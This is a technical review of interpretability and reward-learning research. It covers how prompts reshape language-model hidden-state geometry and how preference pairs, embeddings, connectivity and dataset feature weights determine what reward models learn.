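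The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. For each day, they averaged this state over 36 questions, such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?", and subtracted the average of all seven days. They then correlated the cosine distances between days with the number of steps between them in the new week and, separately, in the normal week. They did the same for months. The models were instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, and the numbers in their names are their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. Each figure is an average over ten scrambled orders.

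| Model | Days, new order | Months, new order | Days, normal order | Months, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

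In the largest models, the new order almost completely replaced the normal one. An eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly represented the new order, with a correlation of 0.08. David and Fomin say that the correlation with the new order rises with size within each family, but the table contains exceptions. Qwen-9B had a lower correlation for days than the smaller Qwen-4B, and the three smaller Gemma models had about the same correlation for months. Qwen-9B also kept the normal order of days while adopting the new order of months, so the same kind of rule can change how a model represents one set of concepts but not another.

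The change is probably much larger than rewording alone would produce. In one comparison with Gemma-31B, switching from the normal order to a scrambled one raised the correlation with the scrambled order from −0.10 to 0.84. By contrast, the similarity matrix from only the one-step questions still had a correlation of 0.74 with the matrix from all 36 questions. This is only a rough baseline, since the two matrices share data and the wording of the rule stays the same.

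Subtracting the average was essential because the raw hidden states make all days look nearly identical and the rule look unimportant. In those states, neighbours in the new week had an average cosine of 0.986 and neighbours in the normal week 0.979. Large shared coordinates cause the same problem when they raise the cosine between unrelated words.

The prompt could also change the overall shape. When it arranged the seven days as a family tree instead of a cycle, days at the same level of the tree moved close together and the ring disappeared. The correlation with levels in the tree was 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B. Trees also formed from everyday nouns such as *apple*, *river* and *chair*, which have no usual order, so the model must have built that structure from the prompt. David and Fomin leave open whether the model built a new structure for the days or rearranged the old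 one.

The questions themselves may create the ring, since answering them requires the new order. In Gemma-31B, the new order still had the higher correlation when the prompt only mentioned a day in passing, but its lead over the normal order fell from 0.90 to 0.52. Part of the effect may therefore depend on the model preparing to answer a question about the order.

How a prompt conveys the new order may also matter. David and Fomin contrast their results with an earlier experiment by C. F. Park and colleagues, who taught a model new relations between the days through examples instead of a stated rule. In that experiment, the normal week still dominated the hidden states, and the new relations appeared only in weaker directions. But the two experiments also used different methods to read the hidden states, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of stating a rule.

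### Swapping one day for another

A pattern in the hidden states might play no part in producing the answer. To test this, David and Fomin edited the hidden states while the model was working. If the question asks for the day after Tuesday, for example, they might replace the hidden state at the word *Tuesday* with the one for Sunday. The answer should then change from Friday to Thursday, which follows Sunday in the example week above.

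The experiment covered all 42 ordered pairs of days under two scrambled orders of the week. With the edit at a middle layer of Gemma-31B, the model always answered with the day that followed the substituted day in the scrambled order. When the prompt gave the normal week, the same edit always produced the day that normally follows. The answer that was correct under the other order appeared only about as often as chance, one time in seven. Inserting random numbers of the same overall size also had no effect beyond chance.

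The edit therefore changes the answer without changing the ring's shape. It changes which day the question is about, and the prompt determines which order the model applies to that day. A model could pass the same test without using the ring, by finding the day in the prompt's list and reading off the next item. David and Fomin measured the ring at a different token, the last one in the prompt, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown which geometric direction carries the effect. A stronger test would move a hidden state part of the way round the ring and check whether the answer changed to match.

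The ring also doesn't reliably indicate what the model can answer immediately. Gemma-31B was always right about the next day in the new week, but its immediate answers to questions about one to six steps were only 57% correct. Working through the steps one at a time raised its accuracy to 100%, and raised Qwen-27B's from 44% to 99%.

### How the same words move in different models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied gentler contexts. They used 23 base models, which have learned only to predict text, from six families. A neutral prompt read "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by a word. Five others pointed to one aspect of the word: its category, how it looks or feels, a typical situation, the emotions it evokes, or general knowledge about it. If r(w, c) is the hidden state at the word w in context c, the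 *displacement* of the word is

φ(w, c) = r(w, c) − r(w, neutral)

Across about 1,000 words, displacements differed in size and direction. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Abstract words tended to deviate more from the average direction than concrete ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation). Hu and colleagues stress that no single direction explains more than 15% of the variation, so adding the same vector to every word would poorly approximate the effect of changing the prompt.

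That figure describes variation around the average displacement, which is itself substantial. The reported spread means that a typical displacement is 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, whereas an unrelated direction in such a large space would be about 90 degrees away. The squared cosines of those angles suggest that all the words share roughly 40% to 60% of a typical displacement, measured by squared length. This shared movement doesn't change the distances between words if every word moves by the same amount. Only differences in movement can change which words are closest, so a prompt can move every word a long way and still have a much smaller effect on similarity.

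The paper's main claim is that different models move words in similar ways. To test it, Hu and colleagues used the movements in one model to predict those in another. They hid a fifth of the words and predicted the movement of each hidden word w as

φ̂(w) = Σ sⱼ φ(wⱼ) / Σ |sⱼ|

Here φ(wⱼ) is the movement of a known word in the second model, and sⱼ is the cosine between the movements of w and wⱼ in the *first* model. If *hope* and *wish* move similarly in Qwen, the method predicts that they will also move similarly in Llama. The predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled weights or random vectors, for three target models and at three depths.

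The models also agreed on how the words relate to one another within each context. Debiased CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models at most depths. Mixing up the contexts reduced the agreement. More capable models moved words more like Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the set. This similarity to Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

### Whether the two papers conflict

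David and Fomin conclude that the geometry a capable model uses depends on the context. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because their relations to one another remain consistent. The experiments compare different things, so these conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

| | David and Fomin | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One model in different contexts | Different models in the same context |
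| Models | 8, mainly instruction-tuned | 23, all base models |
| Prompt | A rule that overrides normal meanings | A phrase that points to one aspect of a word |
| Concepts | Small sets, such as days and months | Hundreds of words |
| Token | The last one in the prompt | The word itself |

Two models can agree with each other in every context even if both change which concepts they treat as similar between contexts. For example, if both arrange the days in the normal order without a rule and in the scrambled order with one, the CKA between them would be high in both cases. This is close to what happened with Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, which both followed the scrambled orders.

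Hu and colleagues' results therefore support the claim that relations between concepts are consistent *across models*. If they also mean that the relations stay the same across contexts within one model, the redefined week is a counterexample, at least for a rule that explicitly cancels the normal meaning. Their setup could be used to test milder changes of context by measuring the CKA between two of the six prompts in a single model and comparing it with the CKA between one prompt and a rewording of it.

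Such a test should use more than one token position. In Gemma-31B, David and Fomin still found the normal order at the word for the day itself, although the new rule came earlier in the prompt. The new order appeared only towards the end of the question. Hu and colleagues read their hidden states at the word, so they might have found the old similarities even in a model that follows the new rule.

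### When the model adapts but similarity does not

*In-context learning* means that a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. It doesn't always affect the model's hidden states in the same way. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the hidden states of successive tokens in Gemma-2-27B as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends.

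In one task, the model read a random walk on a 6 × 6 grid of words, where each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. As the walk grew longer, the model became better at predicting valid next words, and its path through new stretches of the walk became straighter. The effect also appeared when each square of a hidden grid stood for several words, even for steps between word pairs that the prompt had never shown.

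Question-and-answer tasks gave different results. When the prompt gave examples of countries and their capitals, the path straightened over the fixed formatting between each question and its answer, but not over the answers. The analysis included only correct answers, so the model could do the task without straightening the path over the answers. In riddles, the path over the answers bent more as the prompt gave more examples.

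A path can straighten without changing which words are nearest to each other, so straightening doesn't show that similarity has changed. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so they can't tell whether straightening helps. Their work is still a reason to be cautious about null results, because a measure that detects learning from the prompt in one kind of task can miss it in another.

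Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, give an example of a model adapting to a context while the similarities between items hardly change. Their prompts contained a long series of trials with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". The correct response to each word was "left" or "right", and from time to time all the correct responses reversed without warning. A model that infers the reversal can get the remaining words right after a single mistake, whereas one that relearns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word.

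A minority of sessions showed this kind of inference, about 16% for the open-weight models. To see what distinguished these sessions, Zeng and Wang trained linear classifiers on the hidden states. They trained one to tell two words apart in one context and tested it in the other. They trained another to tell the contexts apart using one pair of words and tested it on a different pair. They also measured *parallelism*, which is close to 1 when the direction that separates two conditions stays the same across settings.

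| What the classifier separates | Accuracy without inference | Accuracy with inference | Parallelism without inference | Parallelism with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, tested in the other context | 99.2% | 99.4% | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Two contexts, tested on other words | 75.4% | 85.0% | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The directions separating the words were almost the same in both contexts, whether or not the model inferred the reversal. When it did, its representation of the context carried over better from one word to another. Larger models inferred the reversal more often, and their representations of context also tended to be more regular, so model size may explain some of this difference.

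Two training experiments address this more directly. Fine-tuning the models on similar sequences raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%, and the code for context also became more regular. In the second experiment, Zeng and Wang trained only the geometry, making the directions for context, response and outcome more parallel, which raised the share to 43%. The gain was largest when they trained the higher layers. It was smallest when they trained only the lower layers, where it was not statistically significant. But this training needs labels for the context, response and outcome of each trial, so it may also teach the model which variables matter. Repeating the training with shuffled labels would help separate that effect from the effect of the geometry.

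A simple formula shows how a model can represent a context without changing similarity. Suppose the hidden state for word s in context c is

h(s, c) = a(s) + b(c)

where a(s) depends only on the word and b(c) only on the context. The difference between two words is then a(s) − a(t) in both contexts, so the distance between them can't change. The context can still be read off from any word, because it always shifts the hidden state in the same direction.

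But this shift can't produce the right responses by itself. If the response to "baf" changes from left to right, the response to another word must change from right to left. The same shift can't raise a linear readout's output for one word and lower it for the other. The model therefore has to combine word and context in some other way before it responds. The parallelism of only about 0.5 shows that the shift differs between words. A reward model's scalar head is also a linear readout, so a prompt that moves the hidden states of two replies by the same vector can't change the preference between them.

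## How does similarity decide what a reward model learns from a comparison?

When a reward model learns from one preference pair, its scores for other replies change too. The change in another pair's margin depends on how similar the two pairs' difference vectors are, not on how similar the individual replies are.

### One step of training

The mechanism is easiest to see with frozen embeddings, where training changes only the scalar head w. Let d be the difference vector of a training pair. Its margin is w · d, and its loss under the Bradley–Terry model is −log σ(w · d). The model's error on the pair is e = 1 − σ(w · d), the probability it gives to the wrong reply winning. The gradient of the loss is −e d, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with

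w + η e d

If a test pair has the difference vector d′, its margin was w · d′ before the step, and it changes by

η e (d · d′)

Suppose the embedding has one axis for correctness and one for formality. In the training pair, the preferred reply is one unit more correct and one unit more formal than the other, so d = (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the step adds 0.05 to the weight on each axis. The table shows the effect on four test pairs, each with the more correct reply listed first.

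| Difference vector of the test pair | Inner product with (1, 1) | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): also more formal | 2 | +0.10 |
| (1, 0): equally formal | 1 | +0.05 |
| (1, −1): less formal | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2): much less formal | −1 | −0.05 |

In the last row, training on a correct, formal reply lowers the score advantage of a correct, informal one. The label didn't indicate whether the reply was preferred for its correctness or its formality, so training raised the reward for both.

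The result also depends on how far the embedding stretches each axis. If the formality axis were half as long, the training and test vectors would be (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), and the margin would rise by 0.025 instead of falling by 0.05. Doubling the head's weight on formality would compensate for the shorter axis and leave every current score unchanged. A stretch that makes no difference to a model's scores can therefore decide whether its next lesson helps or harms another pair. (The amounts are for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, would give different ones.)

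A pair counts more when its error is larger. A correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3 has an error of only 0.05, so the model learns little from it. If someone reverses the label, the error becomes 0.95 and the pair has about 20 times as much influence, in the opposite direction. Wrong labels on easy pairs can therefore do a lot of damage. Reversing a label has an equal and opposite effect only if the margin was zero. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that this symmetry always holds for a different update rule, in which a personalised reward model adjusts some of its weights to fit a user's example comparisons.

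Over many steps, the changes to the head add up to a weighted sum of difference vectors, so other pairs can correct a misleading update. Suppose the head starts at (0, 0) and the second training pair is (1, −1), where the preferred reply is more correct but less formal. The two steps add (0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, −0.05), which leaves a head of (0.1, 0). The changes to the formality weight cancel, and the margin of the test pair (1, −2) is now +0.1.

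### Training the whole network

Developers usually train the layers below the head as well. A pair's margin m then depends on all the parameters θ, and one small step changes the margin m′ of a test pair by approximately

η e (∇m · ∇m′)

where ∇m lists how much the training pair's margin would change with each parameter, and ∇m′ does the same for the test pair. For a model with a scalar head, this inner product has two parts:

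∇m · ∇m′ = d · d′ + (the same inner product over the parameters below the head)

The first part is the effect already described. The second is large when the same changes to the lower layers would raise both pairs' margins, so two pairs can affect each other even if their difference vectors are perpendicular. Training the lower layers also moves the embeddings, so similarities measured before training may not predict how later updates on one pair affect other pairs.

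Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π and π₀ are the probabilities of reply y to prompt x after and before training, and β is a constant. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a comparison on the rewards of other replies depends mainly on the similarity of hidden states when the reward model has a scalar head, but more on the exact tokens when the reward is implicit.

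When replies are one token long, a language model's margin of "Yes" over "No" depends on the difference between the two tokens' vectors in its output layer. If DPO trains only this layer, a step on that pair changes only those two vectors. It doesn't affect whether the model prefers "Sure" to "Nope", although the two comparisons mean almost the same thing. With a scalar head, training on the first comparison would also affect the second if the difference between the vectors for "Yes" and "No" were similar to the difference between those for "Sure" and "Nope". In practice DPO also trains the lower layers, so a step on one pair can still have some effect on the other.

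Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models. Those with a scalar head generally did better when the test replies were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, so relying on tokens isn't always a disadvantage. The experiments also count against the alternative explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. In a task of finding routes through a network, an implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but never produced one.

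Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the inner product of gradients to DPO, treating the margin as linear in the parameters. When two replies begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, much as shared features cancel in a difference vector. The cancellation is exact only up to the first differing word, because the model predicts later words from different preceding text. Even so, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in these gradient differences were close to zero.

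In GPT-2, training on one set of comparisons interfered 11 to 35 times less with another set, such as helpfulness with harmlessness, than did supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. Low interference makes it easier to combine separately trained models, but it also means that useful lessons from one set transfer less to the other.

### When the prompt can matter

If a hidden state is just the sum of a prompt part and a response part, the prompt part cancels in the difference vector between two replies. The prompt then can't affect which reply the model prefers or what the model learns from comparing them. The model carries whatever it learns over to every other prompt, including those where it doesn't hold. The feature weights can depend on the prompt only if the prompt and the response interact in the hidden state.

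A simple interaction between prompt and reply is a product. Let c be 1 if the prompt calls for warmth ("Explain this to my frightened daughter") and 0 if it doesn't ("one line, please"). Let the hidden state be (warmth, brevity, c × warmth). A warm, long reply is then (1, 0, c) and a cold, brief one is (0, 1, 0), so their difference is d = (1, −1, c). With a head of (0.5, 1, 1), the warm reply's margin is c − 0.5, so the same head prefers the warm reply by 0.5 under the first prompt and the cold one by 0.5 under the second.

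Even with this interaction, much of what the model learns under one prompt carries over to a prompt where it doesn't apply. If the model trains on the warm reply winning under the first prompt, the inner product with the same pair is 3 under the first prompt and 2 under the second, so two thirds of the effect carries over to a user who asked for one line. Making the third coordinate three times as large would reduce this to 2/11, or 18%. The amount that carries over thus depends on the size of the interaction, which training on both kinds of prompt might increase.

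Researchers can test for an interaction with two prompts and two replies. The quantity

h(x₁, y₁) − h(x₁, y₂) − h(x₂, y₁) + h(x₂, y₂)

is zero if the hidden state is a simple sum. Its inner product with the head is the amount by which the margin changes between the prompts. An interaction perpendicular to the head has no effect on the model's current preferences, but later training could start to use it. Transformers can produce interactions, because the tokens of a reply can draw on the prompt through attention, but nothing guarantees that the interactions match what people want.

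### Equal rewards and similar replies

Two replies with nearly the same hidden state must have nearly the same reward, because

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The converse is false, as the earlier example of correct, warm and brief replies showed. Likewise, two pairs can have equal margins but very different difference vectors, so scores alone don't show whether training on one pair will help with the other. With a head of (1, 1), pairs with difference vectors (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both have a margin of 1, but the vectors' inner product is −4, so training on either pair lowers the margin of the other.

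Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared samples using the hidden states of a language model that was being trained with a reward model. They found that the more similar two samples were in the deep layers, the smaller the gap between their rewards tended to be. Samples with the same preference label were also more similar than samples with different labels, and this difference grew with depth.

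They conclude that deep hidden states capture human preferences, but the correlation could also come from any property that preferred replies share, such as length or formatting. The hidden states also belong to the language model, not the reward model, so they don't show how learning from one comparison would change the reward model's scores for other replies.

### What a richer embedding adds

If an embedding gives two replies the same vector, their difference vector is zero, so the model can't learn anything from comparing them, and anything it learns about one applies fully to the other. A richer embedding would tell them apart, but this can reveal preferences that aren't rationalizable, meaning that no single way of scoring the replies reproduces all of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses this problem.

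Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three replies as follows:

- the first group ranks them 1, 2, 3
- the second group ranks them 2, 3, 1
- the third group ranks them 3, 1, 2

Each group is consistent, but when their labels are combined, two thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model needs a score difference of log 2, about 0.69, to predict a two-thirds share. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit with a single score per reply rates all three equally.

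Dong and colleagues compare a model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true share for every pair. They split the excess into *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different replies as the same, and *agreement cost*, which arises when no score can fit the preferences that remain visible. In their version of the three-reply example, the replies have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and one embedding records only the first feature. Their formula gives the following average excess loss per pair:

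| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Replies 1 and 3 are indistinguishable in the first embedding, which hides the cycle. The second embedding makes the cycle visible but can't remove it, so the total stays the same.

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot replies. As the number of embedding dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse.

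However, each larger embedding in their setting keeps all the information in the smaller ones, so a model that uses it could ignore the extra information and give the same scores as before. With perfect fitting, the total could therefore never rise as the embedding grows. An intermediate optimum must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or the limit their theorems place on the size of score differences.

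They also prove that training the embedding and the reward together may fail to find the best balance. The proof assumes repeated rounds in which the data shifts towards replies that the current model scores highly, so it doesn't directly apply to training on a fixed dataset.

In the example, the cycle disappears if the model's input identifies the group that supplied each label, because each group's ranking fits a single score perfectly. The missing context is the source of the data, which a richer embedding of the replies can't provide.

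### Margins and connectivity

Even when one score can fit all the preferences, the training pairs may not determine it. Given one training pair, (1, 1), a head of (1, 0), which rewards only correctness, and a head of (0, 1), which rewards only formality, both give a margin of 1. On the test pair (1, −2), the correctness head gives a margin of 1 and the formality head gives −2. More training pairs like (1, 1) would not help determine which head is right.

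Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this problem with a quantity called *connectivity*. For two reward functions f and g, they calculate

(average squared disagreement between f and g about the margins of training pairs) / (variance of f − g across test replies to the same prompt)

Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of functions the model could learn. A value near zero means two functions can agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test replies.

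For a linear head, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It measures how much the training pairs differ in the direction they cover least. Suppose correctness and formality vary independently in the test replies, each with a variance of 1. If the better reply in every training pair is more correct and more formal by one unit each, a difference of (1, 1), connectivity is 0. If the better reply is instead less formal in a tenth of the pairs, a difference of (1, −1), connectivity is 0.2, and if this is true of half the pairs, it is 1. Adding a few pairs in which the better reply is less formal can therefore do more to separate the two features than adding many more (1, 1) pairs.

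Generalisation also depends on the true margins, because a small error is enough to reverse the order of two replies with almost equal scores. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two factors in a bound that holds with high probability. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C depends on the kind of model and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Large margins allow a large k, and high connectivity makes the subtracted term small.

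In tests on synthetic data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The bound describes the worst case, and the true reward function may not be among those the training pairs leave uncertain. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

Developers can also affect the margins through the replies they compare. In best-of-N data, the preferred reply is the best of N samples. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the learned margin between two replies grows faster with N when more of the samples rank between them. Developers can therefore widen the margins that matter most by choosing which model to sample from.

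Pukdee and colleagues also tested their theory on four real datasets. They trained a linear head on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, the case in the derivation above, using 10,000 preference pairs from each dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, SHP comes from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All test pairs came from UltraFeedback, and another reward model labeled them.

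| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and it performs best. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that a reward model needs both connectivity and large margins.

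The evidence is suggestive, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin from those of other differences between the datasets. UltraFeedback has an obvious advantage on its own test set, and its labels may follow standards closer to those of the model that labelled the test pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no worse. The table also gives the models' learned margins, whereas the theory concerns the true margins, which can't be observed directly.

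### Naming the features behind a score

The axes of real embeddings aren't labeled with features such as correctness and formality. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to recover nameable features by rewriting an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original embedding from the few nonzero numbers.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this step into a reward model called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary web text, using hidden states from halfway through a Llama 3 model. They then removed the later layers and put a scalar head directly on the autoencoder's features. If zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the head, the reward is

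r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

where m is the number of features. The margin is then a sum of each feature's weight times the difference in its activation between the two replies. The inner product of two difference vectors splits up in the same way, so in principle researchers could see which features carry a lesson from one pair to another.

GPT-4o named the features after reading passages that activated them. The table gives four of the published examples, each with one of its passages.

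| GPT-4o's label | Weight in the head | One passage that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The end of a chemistry calculation |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to answer further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | A description of credit card theft services |

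The signs of the weights look sensible, but some passages fit their labels poorly. For example, an offer to answer further questions is polite rather than ethical, so the second feature may partly reward a friendly closing line. The weights also don't show how much each feature affects preferences. If both answers to a mathematics question activate the calculation feature equally, that feature cancels out of the margin, however large its weight.

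To test whether they could control the model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the head's weight on one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores for the preferred replies to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. The formula guarantees part of this result, because changing wᵢ can affect only replies that activate feature i. The experiment also showed that mostly the intended replies activated it. But the comparison group combined rejected replies to safety prompts with all replies to other prompts, so it could hide a change in the rejected replies' scores. The share of preference pairs that reversed would measure control over the model's preferences more directly.

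SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and 68.4 when the autoencoder's encoder was replaced by a randomly initialised layer of the same size. The pretrained features therefore help the model predict preferences, but this doesn't show that their names are right. Reward training kept the encoder frozen but updated the layers below it, which could learn to activate an existing feature for a new reason, such as the length of a reply, if that improved the predictions.

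SAFER, which Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduce in *SAFER*, applies a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary reward model that has already been trained. It ranks the features by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected replies:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the total activations of feature i over the preferred and rejected replies, and C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and 32 received the highest rating.

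The ranking measures a feature's association with the labels, not its weight in the reward. The autoencoder takes hidden states from three quarters of the way through the network, and the later layers may amplify a feature, reverse its effect or leave it unused. SARM avoids this problem because its head computes the reward directly from the features.

GPT-4o labelled SAFER's top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But the feature's score of +0.59 means it was nearly four times as active, or more, in the preferred replies, and the training data favours safe replies. The feature may respond to replies that describe a harm in order to reject it. Someone who relied on the label alone would wrongly expect the feature to be more active in the rejected replies.

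People and GPT-4o agreed on the safety ratings of over 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. Both saw the same passages, so their agreement shows that they interpreted those passages similarly, but the passages may not reveal what a feature responds to in other text.

Experiments that use the features to alter the training data give better evidence that, as a group, they track something that matters for safety. Shi and colleagues used their 32 features to identify the preference pairs that contributed least to safety, removed them, and trained new reward models on the rest. Removing 4% of the pairs raised a small model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%, while removing the same number at random gave 93.0%. Reversing the labels of pairs chosen with the same features lowered safety accuracy far more than general chat accuracy.

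Testing a feature's label requires replies that differ only in the property it names. If a feature represents ethical considerations, adding one to a reply should change the feature's value, but adding a friendly closing line should not. Removing the feature's contribution from the score should then reverse the preferences that its label predicts.

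## Do reward models reweight features when the context calls for it?

Reward models change some of their preferences when the prompt changes, but they often fail to reverse a preference when the prompt calls for it. On a 2026 benchmark built from such reversals, the best model chose the right reply in 70% of comparisons, while a model that ignored the prompt would get 50%. The labels that reward models learn from also change with context, so no fixed set of feature weights can fit them all.

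### The same feature wins in one dataset and loses in another

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured which features people reward in seven preference datasets, without choosing the features in advance. For each preference pair, the researchers subtracted the second reply's embedding from the first's. They trained a sparse autoencoder to represent these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first reply has more of it and negative if the second does.

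GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example as "uses emojis". To check the description, a second language model uses it to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if these judgements don't correlate with its values. Finally, they fit a logistic regression to the labels for each remaining feature:

P(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

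Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant, so β is the feature's weight for replies of equal length. Movva and colleagues convert this weight into a change in win rate, which is the win rate of replies that have more of the feature than their rival minus the win rate of replies that have less. A change of −31 points means that replies with more of the feature win roughly 35% of the time and replies with less win roughly 65%.

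| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |

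Visitors to LMArena, a website, vote between replies from two chatbots and tend to vote against refusals, but the annotators of HH-RLHF tended to prefer refusals when the request was violent or illegal.

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so no two rows of the table measure exactly the same feature. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model mark which reply had more of each feature in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes raised a reply's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, but annotators in the Community Alignment dataset disliked it.

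Some weights did agree across datasets, with direct answers and structured formatting repeatedly preferred. The paper describes the conflicts as spanning seven datasets, but this comparison covers only five, omitting PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

These weights carry over into reward models. When the researchers trained a small reward model on LMArena votes, it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test.

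### What a data source mixes together

The conflict between Reddit and PRISM could come from differences in the people, the prompts or the way the replies were produced, so it doesn't by itself show that Reddit users and PRISM annotators want different things. On Reddit, people wrote the replies as forum comments, and the labels come from upvotes. PRISM's replies come from 21 language models, and its organisers encouraged annotators to raise contentious topics such as abortion and religion.

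A difference in prompts could reverse the sign of a feature's weight between two datasets, even if all the annotators share the same preferences. Suppose informality adds 10 points to a reply's win rate when the question is casual and takes away 10 points when it is serious. In a dataset where 80% of the questions are casual, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points. In one where 20% are casual, it is −6.

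The cause of the conflict determines what information a reward model needs. If the datasets conflict because their prompts differ, a single model can fit both by weighting informality according to the prompt. If they conflict because the people differ, two users can send the same prompt and want different replies, so the model also needs some information about the user.

Movva and colleagues provide some evidence from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Annotators received the same instructions in both, but Community Alignment's replies all came from one language model, which was prompted to give four answers with diverse values. PRISM's replies differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. PRISM's labels are therefore more informative about style, and Community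 Alignment's about content.

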